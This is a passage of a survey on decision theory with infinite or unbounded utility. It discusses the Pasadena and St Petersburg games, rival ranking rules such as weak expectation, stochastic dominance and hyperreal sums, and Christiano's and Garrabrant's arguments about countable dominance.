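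Baker thinks that the real paradox lies in another game, the alternating St Petersburg game. It has the payoffs of the St Petersburg game, except that every second one is a loss. If the first payoff is a gain, this is the lottery that served earlier as the example of an undefined expectation, with payoffs of 2, −4, 8, −16 and so on. The sum is

$$1 - 1 + 1 - 1 + \cdots$$

In the order of the flips, the running total switches between 1 and 0 forever. No other order gives a finite total either, because each term changes the running total by a full unit, though some orders make it grow to infinity, such as taking two gains before each loss. Giving priority to the order of the flips therefore provides a value for the Pasadena game but not for the alternating game, and Baker is right that the alternating game is harder in this respect. This also weakens the case for relying on order, since a theory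 that could handle the alternating game would need some other principle, which might also give the Pasadena game a value.

Peterson (2013), in *A Generalization of the Pasadena Puzzle*, removes chance from the problem. If an act has infinitely many good and bad effects, all known in advance, their values can form a conditionally convergent series. An act might benefit one person by 1 unit, harm another by 1/2, benefit a third by 1/3, and so on. If these people live at the same time in different places, there are no coin flips to put the effects in order, and the total depends on the order in which someone lists them. Peterson argues that many proposed solutions to the original game fail in this case.

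### Cutting the game short

Another reply, which Nover and Hájek also reject, is to restrict decision theory to finitely many outcomes. Every finite sum has a definite value, but the value depends on where the game is cut off. If the game ends without a payoff after 40 tails, its expected value is 0.68, close to $\ln 2$. If instead the bank pays gains up to flip 39, the player covers losses only up to flip 10, and payoffs beyond these limits count as zero, the expected value is 1.34. If the player covers losses up to flip 40 and the bank pays gains only up to flip 9, it is −0.01. The outcomes left out in these last two cases have total probabilities of about 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 1,500.

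If the bank's payments are limited but the player's losses are not, the expected value is minus infinity, and in the reverse case it is plus infinity. Sprenger and Heesen conclude more generally that ignoring very improbable outcomes is as arbitrary as choosing an order, because there is no special reason to ignore any particular set of outcomes.

*Considering the Pasadena "Paradox"* (2006) denies that the game leads to any paradox and supports this with simulations. Simulated averages do tend to lie near $\ln 2$ after many plays, and *Strong and weak expectations* (Easwaran 2008) uses this fact to build a rule for valuing gambles, called weak expectation. But Easwaran also proved that the average never settles. If the plays go on forever, it is certain to reach arbitrarily high and arbitrarily low values. A simulation of practical length is unlikely to show this, because the largest swings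 come from outcomes that almost never occur.

### Fine's result and the call for new axioms

Neither the sum nor the axioms of expected utility theory restrict the value of the Pasadena game. Terrence Fine showed in 2008 that an agent can assign any finite values to the Pasadena, Altadena and St Petersburg games without violating the standard axioms.

For example, suppose an agent values the Pasadena game at 1,000 units. The game gives a half chance of 2 units and a half chance of continuing after tails on the first flip. By the averaging rule for mixtures, the continuation must be worth 1,998. That continuation gives a half chance of −2 and a half chance of continuing after a second tails, so the game after two tails must be worth 3,998. The agent can keep assigning values this way forever without contradiction. Each continuation still has infinitely many outcomes and no expected utility,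 so no calculation shows that the agent has overvalued it. If the game had a last flip, the final continuation would be a sure payoff with a known utility, which would reveal the error.

The same agent, who values the Pasadena game at 1,000, could value Altadena at 5 and the St Petersburg game at 3. Both of these valuations conflict with dominance. Altadena always pays more than Pasadena, so it should be worth more than 1,000. The St Petersburg game should be worth more than any finite amount, by the earlier argument from shortened games.

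Fine's result could be read as a solution on which the value of the Pasadena game is up to the agent, like the value of a holiday. *Complex Expectations* (Hájek and Nover 2008) instead treats it as a reductio of the standard theory, because a theory that lets an agent prefer Pasadena to Altadena must be missing something. This argument is strong against letting agents rank the two games that way, but less decisive against letting them choose a value for Pasadena alone, since no dominance principle rules out a value of 1,000. Still, an agent that valued the game at a quadrillion units would give up the 100 units in the earlier example for an additional one-in-a-trillion chance of playing.

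Colyvan considered the question of whether to play the Pasadena game ill-posed. Hájek and Nover replied in *Perplexing expectations* (2006) that the question is well posed but the existing axioms are too weak to answer it, and that further axioms might determine the game's value. Adding dominance as an axiom ranks the Altadena game above the Pasadena game but does not determine what either is worth. Goodsell's *Symmetries of Value* (2025) shows that stronger axioms can. Together with dominance and a continuity condition, his symmetry principles make the Pasadena game worth exactly $\ln 2$. They also give the alternating St Petersburg game a value, which is −1/2 if its first payoff is a loss.

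## Ways to compare gambles that have no finite expected utility

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for ranking gambles such as the St Petersburg and Pasadena games. Some rules compare two gambles directly, and others give each gamble a number in place of the missing expected utility. Four comparisons are useful for testing them:

- the St Petersburg game $X$ against $X + 1$, the Petrograd game, which pays one unit more;
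- $X$ against a half chance of $X$, where the player receives the prize only if a separate coin lands heads;
- the Pasadena game against the Altadena game, which pays one unit more;
- the Pasadena game against a sure 0.

Expected utility ranks the two options equally in each of the first two pairs and does not rank them in the other two. In each of the first three pairs, one option seems plainly better. The fourth pair is harder because the total for the Pasadena game depends on the order in which its terms are added.

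### Relative expectation

In 2008 Mark Colyvan proposed taking the difference between two gambles in each state of the world before adding anything up. Meacham states a slightly extended version of this rule. Let $P(s)$ be the probability of state $s$, and let $a(s)$ and $b(s)$ be the utilities that options $a$ and $b$ yield in that state. The relative expectation of $a$ over $b$ is

$$R(a, b) = \sum_s P(s)\,\bigl[a(s) - b(s)\bigr],$$

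provided that the sum has the same value in every order. In the extended version this value can be plus or minus infinity, while Colyvan allowed only finite values. An agent should not choose an option if some alternative has a positive relative expectation over it.

The Petrograd game pays one unit more than $X$ in every state, so its relative expectation over $X$ is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. The same sum gives Altadena a relative expectation of 1 over Pasadena. In the second comparison, $X$ and the half chance of $X$ pay the same if the separate coin lands heads. If it lands tails, $X$ pays its prize and the half chance pays nothing. The differences add up to half of 1 + 1 + 1 + …, so $X$ is better by an infinite amount. In the fourth comparison, the difference between the Pasadena game and 0 is the Pasadena payoff. The sum again depends on the order of its terms, so relative expectation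 does not rank the two.

The rule also can't compare the two games if they use separate coins. There is a half chance that $X$ pays only 2. If the Petrograd coin first lands heads on flip $n$, the Petrograd game then pays $2^n - 1$ more than $X$. Each of these cases contributes $\frac{1}{2} \cdot 2^{-n}(2^n - 1)$, which is close to 1/2 for large $n$, so they add up to infinity. There is also a half chance that the Petrograd game pays only 3, and the cases in which $X$ then pays more add up to infinity too. The relative expectation is therefore undefined, although each game's chances are the same as before. For the same reason, the rule can't establish that two St Petersburg games on separate coins are equally good.

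Meacham's own proposal, Difference Minimizing Theory, is meant to avoid this problem. It pairs the outcomes of two gambles so as to keep the differences small, even if the paired outcomes belong to different states, and compares them pair by pair. For example, if we line up the prizes of $X$ and of a separate Petrograd game from worst to best, each Petrograd prize is one unit larger than the prize at the same rank. The theory implies stochastic dominance and a principle Meacham calls Stochastic Equivalence, by which two options with the same chances of the same utilities are either both permissible or both impermissible.

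Stochastic Equivalence sounds undeniable, but some philosophers reject it. Meacham discusses a proof by Teddy Seidenfeld and colleagues that the principle contradicts a set of other plausible assumptions. The St Petersburg game can illustrate the conflict. Suppose a separate coin is flipped before $X$ is played. Game $Y$ pays $2X$ if that coin lands heads and 2 if it lands tails, and game $Z$ pays 2 on heads and $2X$ on tails. As Nicolaus Bernoulli observed, a half chance of 2 and a half chance of $2X$ give the same prizes with the same chances as $X$, so the principle makes $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ equally good. But however the coins land, $Y$ and $Z$ together pay $2X + 2$, which is 2 more than two copies of $X$. If the differences in value between each game and $X$ are zero, and such differences add up, then 0 equals 2. Anyone who keeps Stochastic Equivalence must therefore deny that the differences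 always add up. Meacham argues that the case against the principle fails.

### Weak expectation

Kenny Easwaran's rule starts from repeated play. A gamble has weak expectation $w$ if, for any margin of error, the chance that the average of $n$ independent plays is further than this from $w$ falls to zero as $n$ grows. Mathematicians call this convergence in probability. It happens exactly when two conditions hold:

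- The chance of a payoff larger than $x$ in size, multiplied by $x$, approaches zero as $x$ grows.
- If payoffs larger than $x$ in size count as zero, the gamble's expected utility approaches $w$ as $x$ grows.

The first condition prevents single payoffs from dominating the average. In $2^{20}$ plays of the Pasadena game, about a million, one payoff of size $2^{20}$ would shift the average by 1. A payoff this large occurs only if the first heads comes on flip 25 or later. The chance of that is $2^{-24}$ per play, or about 1 in 16 over all the plays. For $2^{40}$ plays, about a trillion, the corresponding chance is about 1 in 32. The chance approaches zero, but so slowly that the average can converge in probability and yet, as Easwaran proved, never settle in an endless run of plays. Around play $2^k$, the chance of a large shift is roughly proportional to $1/k$, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3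 + … is infinite, so large shifts keep occurring.

The Pasadena game also meets the second condition. The first two payoffs are equal in absolute value, and each later payoff is larger in absolute value than the one before. Raising the cut-off therefore adds the terms in the order of the flips, and the total approaches $\ln 2$. Altadena's weak expectation is $1 + \ln 2$, so by weak expectation Altadena is better than Pasadena, and Pasadena is better than a sure 0.

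The St Petersburg game fails both conditions. In $2^{20}$ plays, the chance of at least one prize of $2^{20}$ or more is about 86 percent, and it stays near that level for $2^{40}$ plays and prizes of $2^{40}$ or more. The average prize does not converge to a finite value, and neither does the average for the Petrograd game or for a half chance of $X$. Weak expectation therefore does not rank the gambles in the first two comparisons.

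The value $\ln 2$ depends on treating large gains and large losses alike, though the exact cut-offs don't matter much. If gains count up to ten times the limit on losses, the total still approaches $\ln 2$, because the first condition makes the extra gains negligible. The total changes if one limit is a power of the other. If gains count up to $x^2$ and losses only up to $x$, there are about two gains for every loss, and the total approaches 1.04. If losses count up to $x^5$ and gains only up to $x$, the total approaches −0.11, so an agent using this rule would refuse to play. Repeated play supports the symmetric limits, because the actual average over many plays stays close to $\ln 2$ with high probability.

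It is less clear whether this matters to someone who will play only once. In *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, Alexander (2011) uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that weak expectation can be a very poor measure of what a single play is worth, and concludes that we shouldn't use it to price one without further information.

Changing one prize shows how far a weak expectation can be from a typical result. Suppose we raise the Pasadena game's payoff for a first heads on flip 40 by $100 \times 2^{40}$, or about 110 trillion units. The weak expectation rises by 100, to about 100.7, although the change affects only about one play in a trillion. Ordinary expected utility can also be far from a typical result, so this example alone isn't a special objection to Easwaran. But if an agent satisfies the standard axioms, its utilities already reflect how it values single finite gambles. Those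 axioms don't link the value of a single Pasadena play to its weak expectation, so that link needs a separate argument.

Luc Lauwers and Peter Vallentyne combined Colyvan's rule with Easwaran's in 2016. They take the difference between two options in each state, as Colyvan does, and find the weak expectation of that difference. The difference between Petrograd and $X$ is always 1, so its average is 1. As the gamble is repeated, the probability that the average difference between $X$ and a half chance of $X$ exceeds any given number approaches 1. Altadena is ahead of Pasadena by 1, and Pasadena is ahead of 0 by $\ln 2$. The combined rule ranks all four pairs.

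Separate coins remain a problem, because the difference between a Petrograd game on one coin and $X$ on another has no weak expectation. Single large prizes keep shifting the average. If we ignore differences above some limit and keep raising the limit, the expected difference is close to 1 for most limits but repeatedly drops to about 1/2. Lauwers and Vallentyne allow values to be intervals instead of single numbers, and an interval from 1/2 to 1 would still favour the Petrograd game.

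However, the same calculation also gives values between 1/2 and 1 when applied to $Y$ and $X$, so it would favour $Y$ even though the two have exactly the same chances of the same prizes. According to Meacham, Lauwers and Vallentyne are among those who argue for giving up Stochastic Equivalence.

### Stochastic dominance as a decision rule

One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of utility and more likely to reach some level. Most theories treat avoiding dominated options as a minimum requirement. Tarsney proposes it as the only requirement, so that an option is permissible if and only if no alternative stochastically dominates it.

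He illustrates the principle with two tickets for a coin flip. One pays \$1 on heads, and the other pays \$2 on tails. The first does better on heads, but both have a half chance of paying at least \$1, and only the second can pay \$2. If the first ticket instead paid its dollar on tails, its chances would be unchanged, and the second ticket would never do worse. So if only the chances matter, a rational agent must prefer the second ticket.

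The rule depends only on the probabilities of the payoffs, so it doesn't matter whether two games use the same coin tosses. The Petrograd game dominates $X$, and Altadena dominates Pasadena. $X$ also dominates a half chance of $X$, since it is twice as likely to reach any positive level. The Pasadena game and a sure 0 are both permissible, because the game could end in a gain or a loss.

The rule seems far too permissive for everyday choices. It allows an agent to prefer a 51 percent chance of saving 10 lives to a 50 percent chance of saving 1,000. It also allows an agent to prefer a guaranteed 3 units to the St Petersburg game, because the game yields only 2 units half of the time.

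Tarsney replies that this changes once we account for the agent's uncertainty about the rest of the world. Suppose an agent cares about the total value in the world. That total is the value that results from the agent's choice plus a background amount, which the choice does not affect and the agent is uncertain about.

Consider a gamble that is equally likely to save two lives or cause one death, compared with doing nothing. Without background uncertainty, neither option dominates. With it, we can ask how each option affects the chance that the total reaches some level $x$:

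- The gamble lifts the total to $x$ or above if it saves two lives and the background amount is less than $x$ by up to 2 units.
- It brings the total below $x$ if it causes a death and the background amount is between $x$ and $x + 1$.

The good and bad results are equally likely, but the first range is twice as wide as the second. The gamble therefore raises the chance of reaching $x$ unless background amounts in the second range are much more probable than those in the first. If the background density never varies by more than a factor of 2 within any three units, the gamble raises this chance for every $x$, so it dominates doing nothing.

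Tarsney proves a general version of this. If two options have finitely many payoffs, the one with higher expected utility stochastically dominates the other when the tails of the background distribution fall no faster than exponentially and the distribution is spread widely enough. With even a small amount of background uncertainty, stochastic dominance can give nearly the same rankings as expected utility. In one of Tarsney's examples, the agent is 95 percent sure that the background amount is between −500 and 500 lives, and the distribution's tails fall exponentially. An option causes one death with probability 0.5, saves two lives with probability $p$, and otherwise changes nothing. It has higher expected utility than doing nothing if $p$ is above 0.25, and it stochastically dominates doing nothing if $p$ is above about 0.2523.

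The agreement is much looser for small chances of large payoffs. If the option saves 2,000 lives instead of two, it has higher expected utility once $p$ exceeds 0.00025. But with the same background, it dominates only if $p$ is above about 0.003, twelve times as high. A larger prize hardly lowers this threshold, which never falls below about 0.003. Tarsney shows that some such threshold always exists unless the better option already dominates without the background. A more spread-out background lowers the threshold but doesn't remove it.

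With the original background, the St Petersburg game dominates any sure gain below about 7.7 units. An agent that follows Tarsney's rule must choose the game over these amounts but may choose any larger sure gain instead. A background a million times more spread out raises this threshold only to about 27 units.

Background uncertainty of this kind does not settle whether to play the Pasadena game. As losses in the game get larger, their probability falls far more slowly than exponentially. Playing therefore makes both extremely low and extremely high totals more likely, so neither playing nor declining dominates.

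Tarsney acknowledges that it seems implausible at first that uncertainty about distant people whom the agent cannot affect should determine whether to take a gamble. The reasoning is easier to accept for an agent that cares about total value, because doing nothing does not guarantee any particular total. An agent that cares only about the result of its own act may face little background uncertainty, and for that agent the rule remains permissive.

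### Surreal utilities

Another approach keeps the expected utility formula but replaces the single symbol for infinity with many different infinite numbers. In *Surreal Decisions*, Eddy Keming Chen and Daniel Rubio do this with the surreal numbers, which John Conway introduced in the 1970s. A left set $L$ and a right set $R$ define each surreal number $\{L \mid R\}$, where every member of $L$ is smaller than every member of $R$. The number is the simplest one that lies between the two sets.

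If both sets are empty, the number is 0. The number 1 is $\{0 \mid \}$, and 1/2 is $\{0 \mid 1\}$. Putting all the whole numbers on the left gives the infinite number $\omega = \{0, 1, 2, 3, \ldots \mid \}$. Further steps produce $\omega - 1$, which is smaller than $\omega$ but larger than every whole number, and $1/\omega$, which is positive but smaller than every positive fraction.

Surreal numbers obey the ordinary rules of arithmetic, so $\omega + 1$ is larger than $\omega$, half of $\omega$ is smaller than $\omega$, and $\omega - \omega = 0$. This resolves the earlier problem of the three coin flips that yield infinite utility on heads and 0, 10,000 or −10,000 on tails. If the infinite utility is $\omega$, the flips are worth $0.5\omega$, $0.5\omega + 5{,}000$ and $0.5\omega - 5{,}000$, so the agent is no longer indifferent among them. A coin that yields $\omega$ with a 90 percent chance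 and $-\omega$ otherwise is worth $0.8\omega$, whereas the standard theory gives infinity minus infinity.

Chen and Rubio also prove a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem in which probabilities can be surreal too. This restores the Continuity axiom. If three prizes have utilities 1, 2 and $\omega$, a gamble that gives the largest prize with probability $1/(\omega - 1)$ and the smallest prize otherwise is exactly as good as the middle prize for certain.

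They apply the theory to Pascal's Wager. A person could decide to accept the wager only if a coin lands heads. If salvation has the value $\infty$, this mixed strategy is as good as accepting outright, but if salvation is worth $\omega$, accepting outright is better. The theory doesn't vindicate Pascal, because when several religions offer infinite rewards or punishments, the best choice depends on how probable the agent thinks each one is.

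None of this ranks the four pairs, because Chen and Rubio limit their theory to finitely many states and each of the games has infinitely many outcomes. Extending it to infinitely many states requires a theory of infinite surreal sums, which they leave to future work.

### Hyperreal sums

Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, applies a different set of infinite numbers to the sums themselves. An infinite sequence of real numbers represents each hyperreal number. The sequence 5, 5, 5, … represents the ordinary number 5, and 1, 2, 3, … represents an infinite number that Ord also calls $\omega$. Arithmetic works position by position, so $\omega + 1$ is 2, 3, 4, …, and $2\omega$ is 2, 4, 6, …

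The usual value of an infinite sum is the limit of its running totals. Ord instead uses the hyperreal number that the whole sequence of running totals represents. The running totals of 1 + 1 + 1 + … are 1, 2, 3, …, so the sum is $\omega$, while 2 + 2 + 2 + … is $2\omega$. Convergent sums get their usual values to within an infinitely small amount. For example, 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … is $1 - 2^{-\omega}$.

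One sequence represents a larger number than another if it is larger at all but finitely many positions. But neither may stay ahead. The running totals of the alternating St Petersburg game are 1, 0, 1, 0, … if its first payoff is a gain. To decide whether this is 0 or 1, the construction must count either the odd positions or the even positions as a "large" set. More generally:

- For every set of positions, exactly one of the set and its complement is large.
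- Any set that contains a large set is large.
- The overlap of two large sets is large.
- Any set that lacks only finitely many positions is large.

Mathematicians call a collection of large sets that meets these conditions a free ultrafilter. There are many free ultrafilters, but no one can fully specify one, because the construction relies on the axiom of choice. If the set of odd positions is large, the alternating game is worth 1, and otherwise 0. Ord calls a claim determinately true if it holds for every ultrafilter, and indeterminate if it holds for only some. He also suggests averaging over ultrafilters, but notes that this average is hard to define. If the odd and even positions had equal weight, the average for this game would be 1/2. Goodsell's axioms give −1/2 for the version with gains and losses swapped.

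The value of the St Petersburg game depends on how we arrange the sum. Adding one term for each toss gives 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is $\omega$. Ord prefers to add the terms by utility level, multiplying each level 1, 2, 3, … by its probability. Only levels 2, 4, 8 and so on contribute, and each adds 1. The running totals are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, …, so the total at level $n$ is $\log_2 n$ rounded down. The game is therefore worth $\log_2 \omega$ rounded down, which is infinite but far smaller than $\omega$. If $\omega$ were a million, the first method would give a million and the second would give 19.

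The standard theory gives infinity for both arrangements. Hyperreals allow finer distinctions, but they also make a sum of purely positive terms depend on the order of the terms, and the order can affect decisions. Suppose an eternal life is worth $\omega$. If we sum by level, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it is better than the St Petersburg game, because $\omega$ divided by a trillion is still larger than $\log_2 \omega$. If we sum by toss, the game is worth as much as the eternal life.

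On either arrangement, a half chance of $X$ is worth half as much as $X$. The Pasadena game is worth $\ln 2$ and Altadena $1 + \ln 2$, each give or take an infinitely small amount, provided that the sum by level treats gains and losses of the same size together. The comparison between $X$ and the Petrograd game is less straightforward. Summing by toss gives the Petrograd game an advantage of almost exactly 1. Summing by level gives these running totals:

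| Utility level reached | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| $X + 1$ | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 3.875 |

The total for $X$ is higher at 2, 4, 8 and every later power of 2, because each Petrograd prize comes one level later. The difference at these levels shrinks towards zero but never disappears. At all other levels from 3 on, the Petrograd total is higher. Under some ultrafilters, the powers of 2 form a large set, and the Petrograd game is then worth slightly less than $X$, although it pays more however the coin lands. The ranking is therefore indeterminate on Ord's approach.

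Ord recognises that changing every prize moves the terms to different levels, so doubling all the prizes doesn't reliably double a game's value. For instance, $2X$ is worth 2 units less than twice the value of $X$. Nicolaus's method showed that a theory of this kind can't satisfy both the doubling rule and the averaging rule, and summing by level violates the doubling rule.

As a possible remedy, Ord suggests adding up utility across probability, from the worst outcomes to the best, and stopping at a probability of $1 - 1/\omega$. Doubling the prizes then doubles the value, and the Petrograd game is worth almost exactly 1 more than $X$. Ord thinks this might make values proportional to both utility and probability. But the method violates the averaging rule instead, because it makes a half chance of $X$ worth half a unit less than half the value of $X$.

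Another limitation Ord lists is that he has no principled reason to stop the sum at $\omega$ rather than at $\omega/2$, which would also include every finite term. He considers declaring $\omega$ to be the unit, as people once chose a particular metal bar to define the metre. A similar doubt applies to his choice to stop $1/\omega$ short of a point where a function becomes infinite.

For integrals, his method uses only the running total at whole numbers, so it assigns 0 to an integral whose running total swings between −1 and 1 forever but is 0 at every whole number. The method's results may be infinite, but its inputs must be ordinary real numbers, so an agent can't directly use it to value a gamble with infinitely many prizes if those prizes are themselves infinite sums.

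Ord also faces the earlier objection that anyone who trades a sure outcome for a St Petersburg ticket of equal value is certain to regret it. He considers denying that any sure outcome can be worth $\log_2 \omega$ rounded down, but infinite streams of benefits can have values of this size. His best guess is that we should reject the principle that a gamble is never worth more than any of its possible outcomes.

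Critics might also ask what the infinite numbers add. On Ord's approach, one gamble is determinately better than another only if its running total is ahead from some point on, and we can check that without hyperreals. Ord accepts this but compares the objection to saying that irrational numbers are unnecessary because sequences of fractions approach them. Numbers let us state differences and ratios and use the results in further calculations. This is a reasonable defence of the notation, but it doesn't help us compare gambles when neither total stays ahead.

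### The verdicts side by side

The table shows which option each rule ranks higher.

| Rule | $X$ or $X + 1$ | $X$ or half chance of $X$ | Pasadena or Altadena | Pasadena or 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | equal | equal | no ranking | no ranking |
| Relative expectation | $X + 1$, on the same coin | $X$ | Altadena | no ranking |
| Weak expectation | no ranking | no ranking | Altadena | Pasadena |
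| Weak expectation of differences | $X + 1$, on the same coin | $X$ | Altadena | Pasadena |
| Stochastic dominance | $X + 1$ | $X$ | Altadena | no ranking |
| Surreal utilities | not covered | not covered | not covered | not covered |
| Hyperreal sum by level | depends on ultrafilter | $X$ | Altadena | Pasadena |
| Hyperreal sum by toss | $X + 1$ | $X$ | Altadena | Pasadena |

Four rules rank the Pasadena game above 0, but their support is not fully independent. They all give $\ln 2$ because they add the terms in the order of the flips or, equivalently for this game, count gains and losses up to the same size. Someone who doubts that there is any reason to favor this order would doubt all four rankings. Relative expectation and stochastic dominance don't rely on an order, so they don't rank the game against 0.

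Leaving the comparison open can also lead to a sure loss. Neither the Pasadena game nor a sure 1 stochastically dominates the other, so Tarsney's rule permits an agent that considers each choice separately to exchange a sure 1 for the game. The rule then permits the agent to exchange the game for a sure 0, so it ends up with 0 when it could have kept 1. An agent that values the game at $\ln 2$ would refuse both exchanges.

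## Which principles of rational choice conflict with unbounded utility

Each rule in the previous section fails to rank some pairs of gambles or ranks them oddly. There may be no better rule, because an agent with unbounded utility cannot satisfy all the principles that make expected utility attractive. The most important of these is countable dominance, the principle that replacing each of infinitely many lotteries in a mixture with a better one makes the mixture better. For a mixture of finitely many lotteries, this follows from Independence and Transitivity, because the agent can replace the lotteries one at a time.

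### A lottery that is better than itself

In 2022 the computer scientist Paul Christiano gave a short proof that countable dominance is incompatible with unbounded utility. It begins with a baseline outcome $x_0$ and an endless series of outcomes $x_1, x_2, x_4, x_8, \ldots$, each more than twice as good as the last. The agent therefore prefers a half chance of $x_1$, with $x_0$ otherwise, to $x_0$ for certain; a half chance of $x_2$, with $x_0$ otherwise, to $x_1$ for certain; and so on up the series. Utilities of 0, 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on produce these preferences, because half of each number after 0 is more than the number before it.

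Now consider the lottery

$$L = \tfrac12 x_0 + \tfrac14 x_1 + \tfrac18 x_2 + \tfrac1{16} x_4 + \cdots$$

Each outcome in $L$ is worse than a half chance of the next one. If we replace every outcome in this way, countable dominance implies that the result is better than $L$:

$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac12 x_0 + \tfrac12 x_1\right) + \tfrac14\left(\tfrac12 x_0 + \tfrac12 x_2\right) + \tfrac18\left(\tfrac12 x_0 + \tfrac12 x_4\right) + \cdots$$

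But the total probability of $x_0$ in this lottery is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2. The probability of $x_1$ is 1/4, that of $x_2$ is 1/8, and that of $x_4$ is 1/16. These are the probabilities in $L$, so the new lottery is $L$, and $L$ is better than itself.

The proof only regroups probabilities, whose order doesn't matter because they are positive and sum to 1. It never adds utilities, so replacing real utilities with surreal or hyperreal ones doesn't avoid the result. The proof also doesn't assume Completeness or Transitivity. Christiano adds that "more than twice as good" could be replaced with "0.00001% better", which brings the result close to an argument by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas about tiny chances of enormous payoffs.

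An agent that assigns $L$ an expected utility of plus infinity avoids the contradiction by giving up countable dominance. It regards the improved lottery as no better than $L$, because both have infinite expected utility. Some people find this acceptable, since it isn't obvious why anyone with infinite expected utility should want more. But such an agent is also indifferent between a gamble with a 99 percent chance of the St Petersburg game and a 1 percent chance of a billion years of torture, and a gamble with those chances reversed.

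Christiano's second proof rules out this kind of indifference. It assumes a weaker form of countable dominance, in which replacing each component with one that is at least as good makes the mixture at least as good. It also assumes Transitivity and a principle of intermediate mixtures, by which any mixture of a better and a worse lottery lies strictly between the two. We take every outcome in the series to be better than $x_0$, and make each prize two-thirds as likely as the one before:

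$$M = \tfrac13 x_0 + \tfrac29 x_1 + \tfrac4{27} x_2 + \tfrac8{81} x_4 + \cdots$$

Replacing $x_1$ with $x_0$ does not improve $M$, and it raises the chance of $x_0$ to 5/9. We then pair each remaining prize with an equal chance of $x_0$. The pairs use up 4/9 of the probability of $x_0$ and leave 1/9:

$$\tfrac19 x_0 + \tfrac8{27}\left(\tfrac12 x_0 + \tfrac12 x_2\right) + \tfrac{16}{81}\left(\tfrac12 x_0 + \tfrac12 x_4\right) + \cdots$$

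Each pair is better than the next prize down, so we can replace the first pair with $x_1$, the second with $x_2$, and so on, without improving the lottery. The result is

$$N = \tfrac19 x_0 + \tfrac8{27} x_1 + \tfrac{16}{81} x_2 + \tfrac{32}{243} x_4 + \cdots$$

$M$ is therefore at least as good as $N$. But $M$ is a mixture of $x_0$ with probability 1/4 and $N$ with probability 3/4, and $N$ is better than $x_0$ because it is at least as good as a mixture of $x_0$ and $x_1$. By intermediate mixtures, $M$ is therefore worse than $N$, which is a contradiction.

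### When outcomes are unbounded in both directions

If there are arbitrarily bad outcomes as well as arbitrarily good ones, an even weaker principle fails. It holds that a mixture of lotteries that are all at least as good as some outcome is itself at least as good as that outcome, and likewise for "at most as good". Suppose a lottery yields utilities of 1, −3, 9, −27, 81 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. We can divide it into two-outcome gambles in two ways:

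- If we pair the first outcome with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, the first member of each pair is twice as likely as the second. The pairs have expected utilities of $\frac23 \cdot 1 - \frac13 \cdot 3 = -\frac13$, then $\frac23 \cdot 9 - \frac13 \cdot 27 = -3$, then −27, and so on.
- If we leave the first outcome alone and pair the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on, the parts have expected utilities of 1, then $-\frac23 \cdot 3 + \frac13 \cdot 9 = 1$, then 9, and so on.

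The first division implies that the lottery is at most as good as a utility of −1/3, but the second implies that it is at least as good as a utility of 1. The calculation uses expected utility only for gambles with two outcomes, where nobody disputes how to apply it.

The alternating St Petersburg game, with payoffs of −2, 4, −8, 16 and so on, conflicts with an even weaker principle, that a mixture of lotteries each exactly as good as 0 is also as good as 0. If we pair the game's outcomes from the start, every pair is worth exactly 0, so the principle values the game at 0. If we leave out the first outcome and pair the rest, those pairs are also worth 0, so the game becomes a half chance of −2 and a half chance of 0, which is worth −1. An agent can't accept both values, so it must reject the principle.

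Christiano found this stranger than giving up dominance. He thought the easiest response was to abandon unbounded utility. He suggested that anyone unwilling to do that should stop basing preferences on probability distributions and look for another way to represent uncertainty.

### Admitting only lotteries whose sums converge

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant proposed the less drastic response of allowing only lotteries whose expected utility converges absolutely. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms use mixtures of only two lotteries at a time, so they don't require the agent to rank $L$. On this view, the problem comes from combining large utilities with probabilities that fall too slowly.

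Lotteries that are admissible under Garrabrant's restriction remain admissible after the operations that an agent normally performs. A mixture of two lotteries with absolutely convergent sums also has an absolutely convergent sum. Learning that an event of probability 1/1,000 has occurred can multiply the sum of absolute values by at most 1,000, so the sum remains finite. Countable dominance also holds whenever the mixtures involved are admissible, because their expected utilities are then weighted averages of their parts' expected utilities. Christiano's proofs don't apply under the restriction because they start from $L$, which is not admissible.

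However, the agent then has no preference about a St Petersburg game if someone describes one, and it must believe that extremely good and bad events are extremely unlikely. Christiano doubted that his own beliefs met this condition, because the number of happy people the universe might contain seemed to him to have a divergent expectation, as the St Petersburg game does.

A stricter version allows only lotteries with finitely many outcomes. Christiano objects to this with the example of parents deciding how to raise a child. The child may later face any of infinitely many decisions, each with finitely many outcomes. The parents' choice affects what the child would do in all of them, so their own decision seems to have infinitely many possible outcomes.

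### Swapping tickets and avoiding information

Violating these principles also affects behaviour, because a St Petersburg ticket is worth more to its holder than any prize it can pay. Suppose that a woman who values every dollar equally holds ticket A. A trader tells her that the first heads came on the fourth flip, so the ticket pays 16 dollars. He offers her ticket B, for a new series of flips, in exchange for her prize and another 100 dollars. She values B above any sum of money, so she accepts. She would have accepted whatever the result, so she was bound to end up with B minus 100 dollars. Before she learned the result, that was clearly worse than A, because both tickets had the same chance of paying each prize.

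The trader can now reveal the result of B and offer ticket C on the same terms. After ten such swaps, the ticket holder has paid 1,000 dollars without collecting a prize. Each new ticket has a 63 in 64 chance of paying less than the fee.

A holder who foresees this may pay not to learn the result. Russell and Isaacs give the example of Lin, who can pay 50 dollars to avoid a meeting where she would learn the result of A and could then pay 100 dollars to exchange A for B. She predicts that she would make the exchange, and she currently prefers A minus 50 dollars to B minus 100 dollars, so she pays to avoid the meeting. She could have attended and kept A at no cost.

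In another version, Lin spends 50 dollars on a trip to exchange A for B plus 100 dollars. On arrival she learns that B pays only 16 dollars. She goes home with A, having wasted the 50 dollars.

Few traders could credibly promise unlimited prizes, so nobody is likely to run such a scheme. But the standard arguments for Independence rely on similarly idealised traders, so someone who accepts those arguments can't easily dismiss this one as unrealistic.

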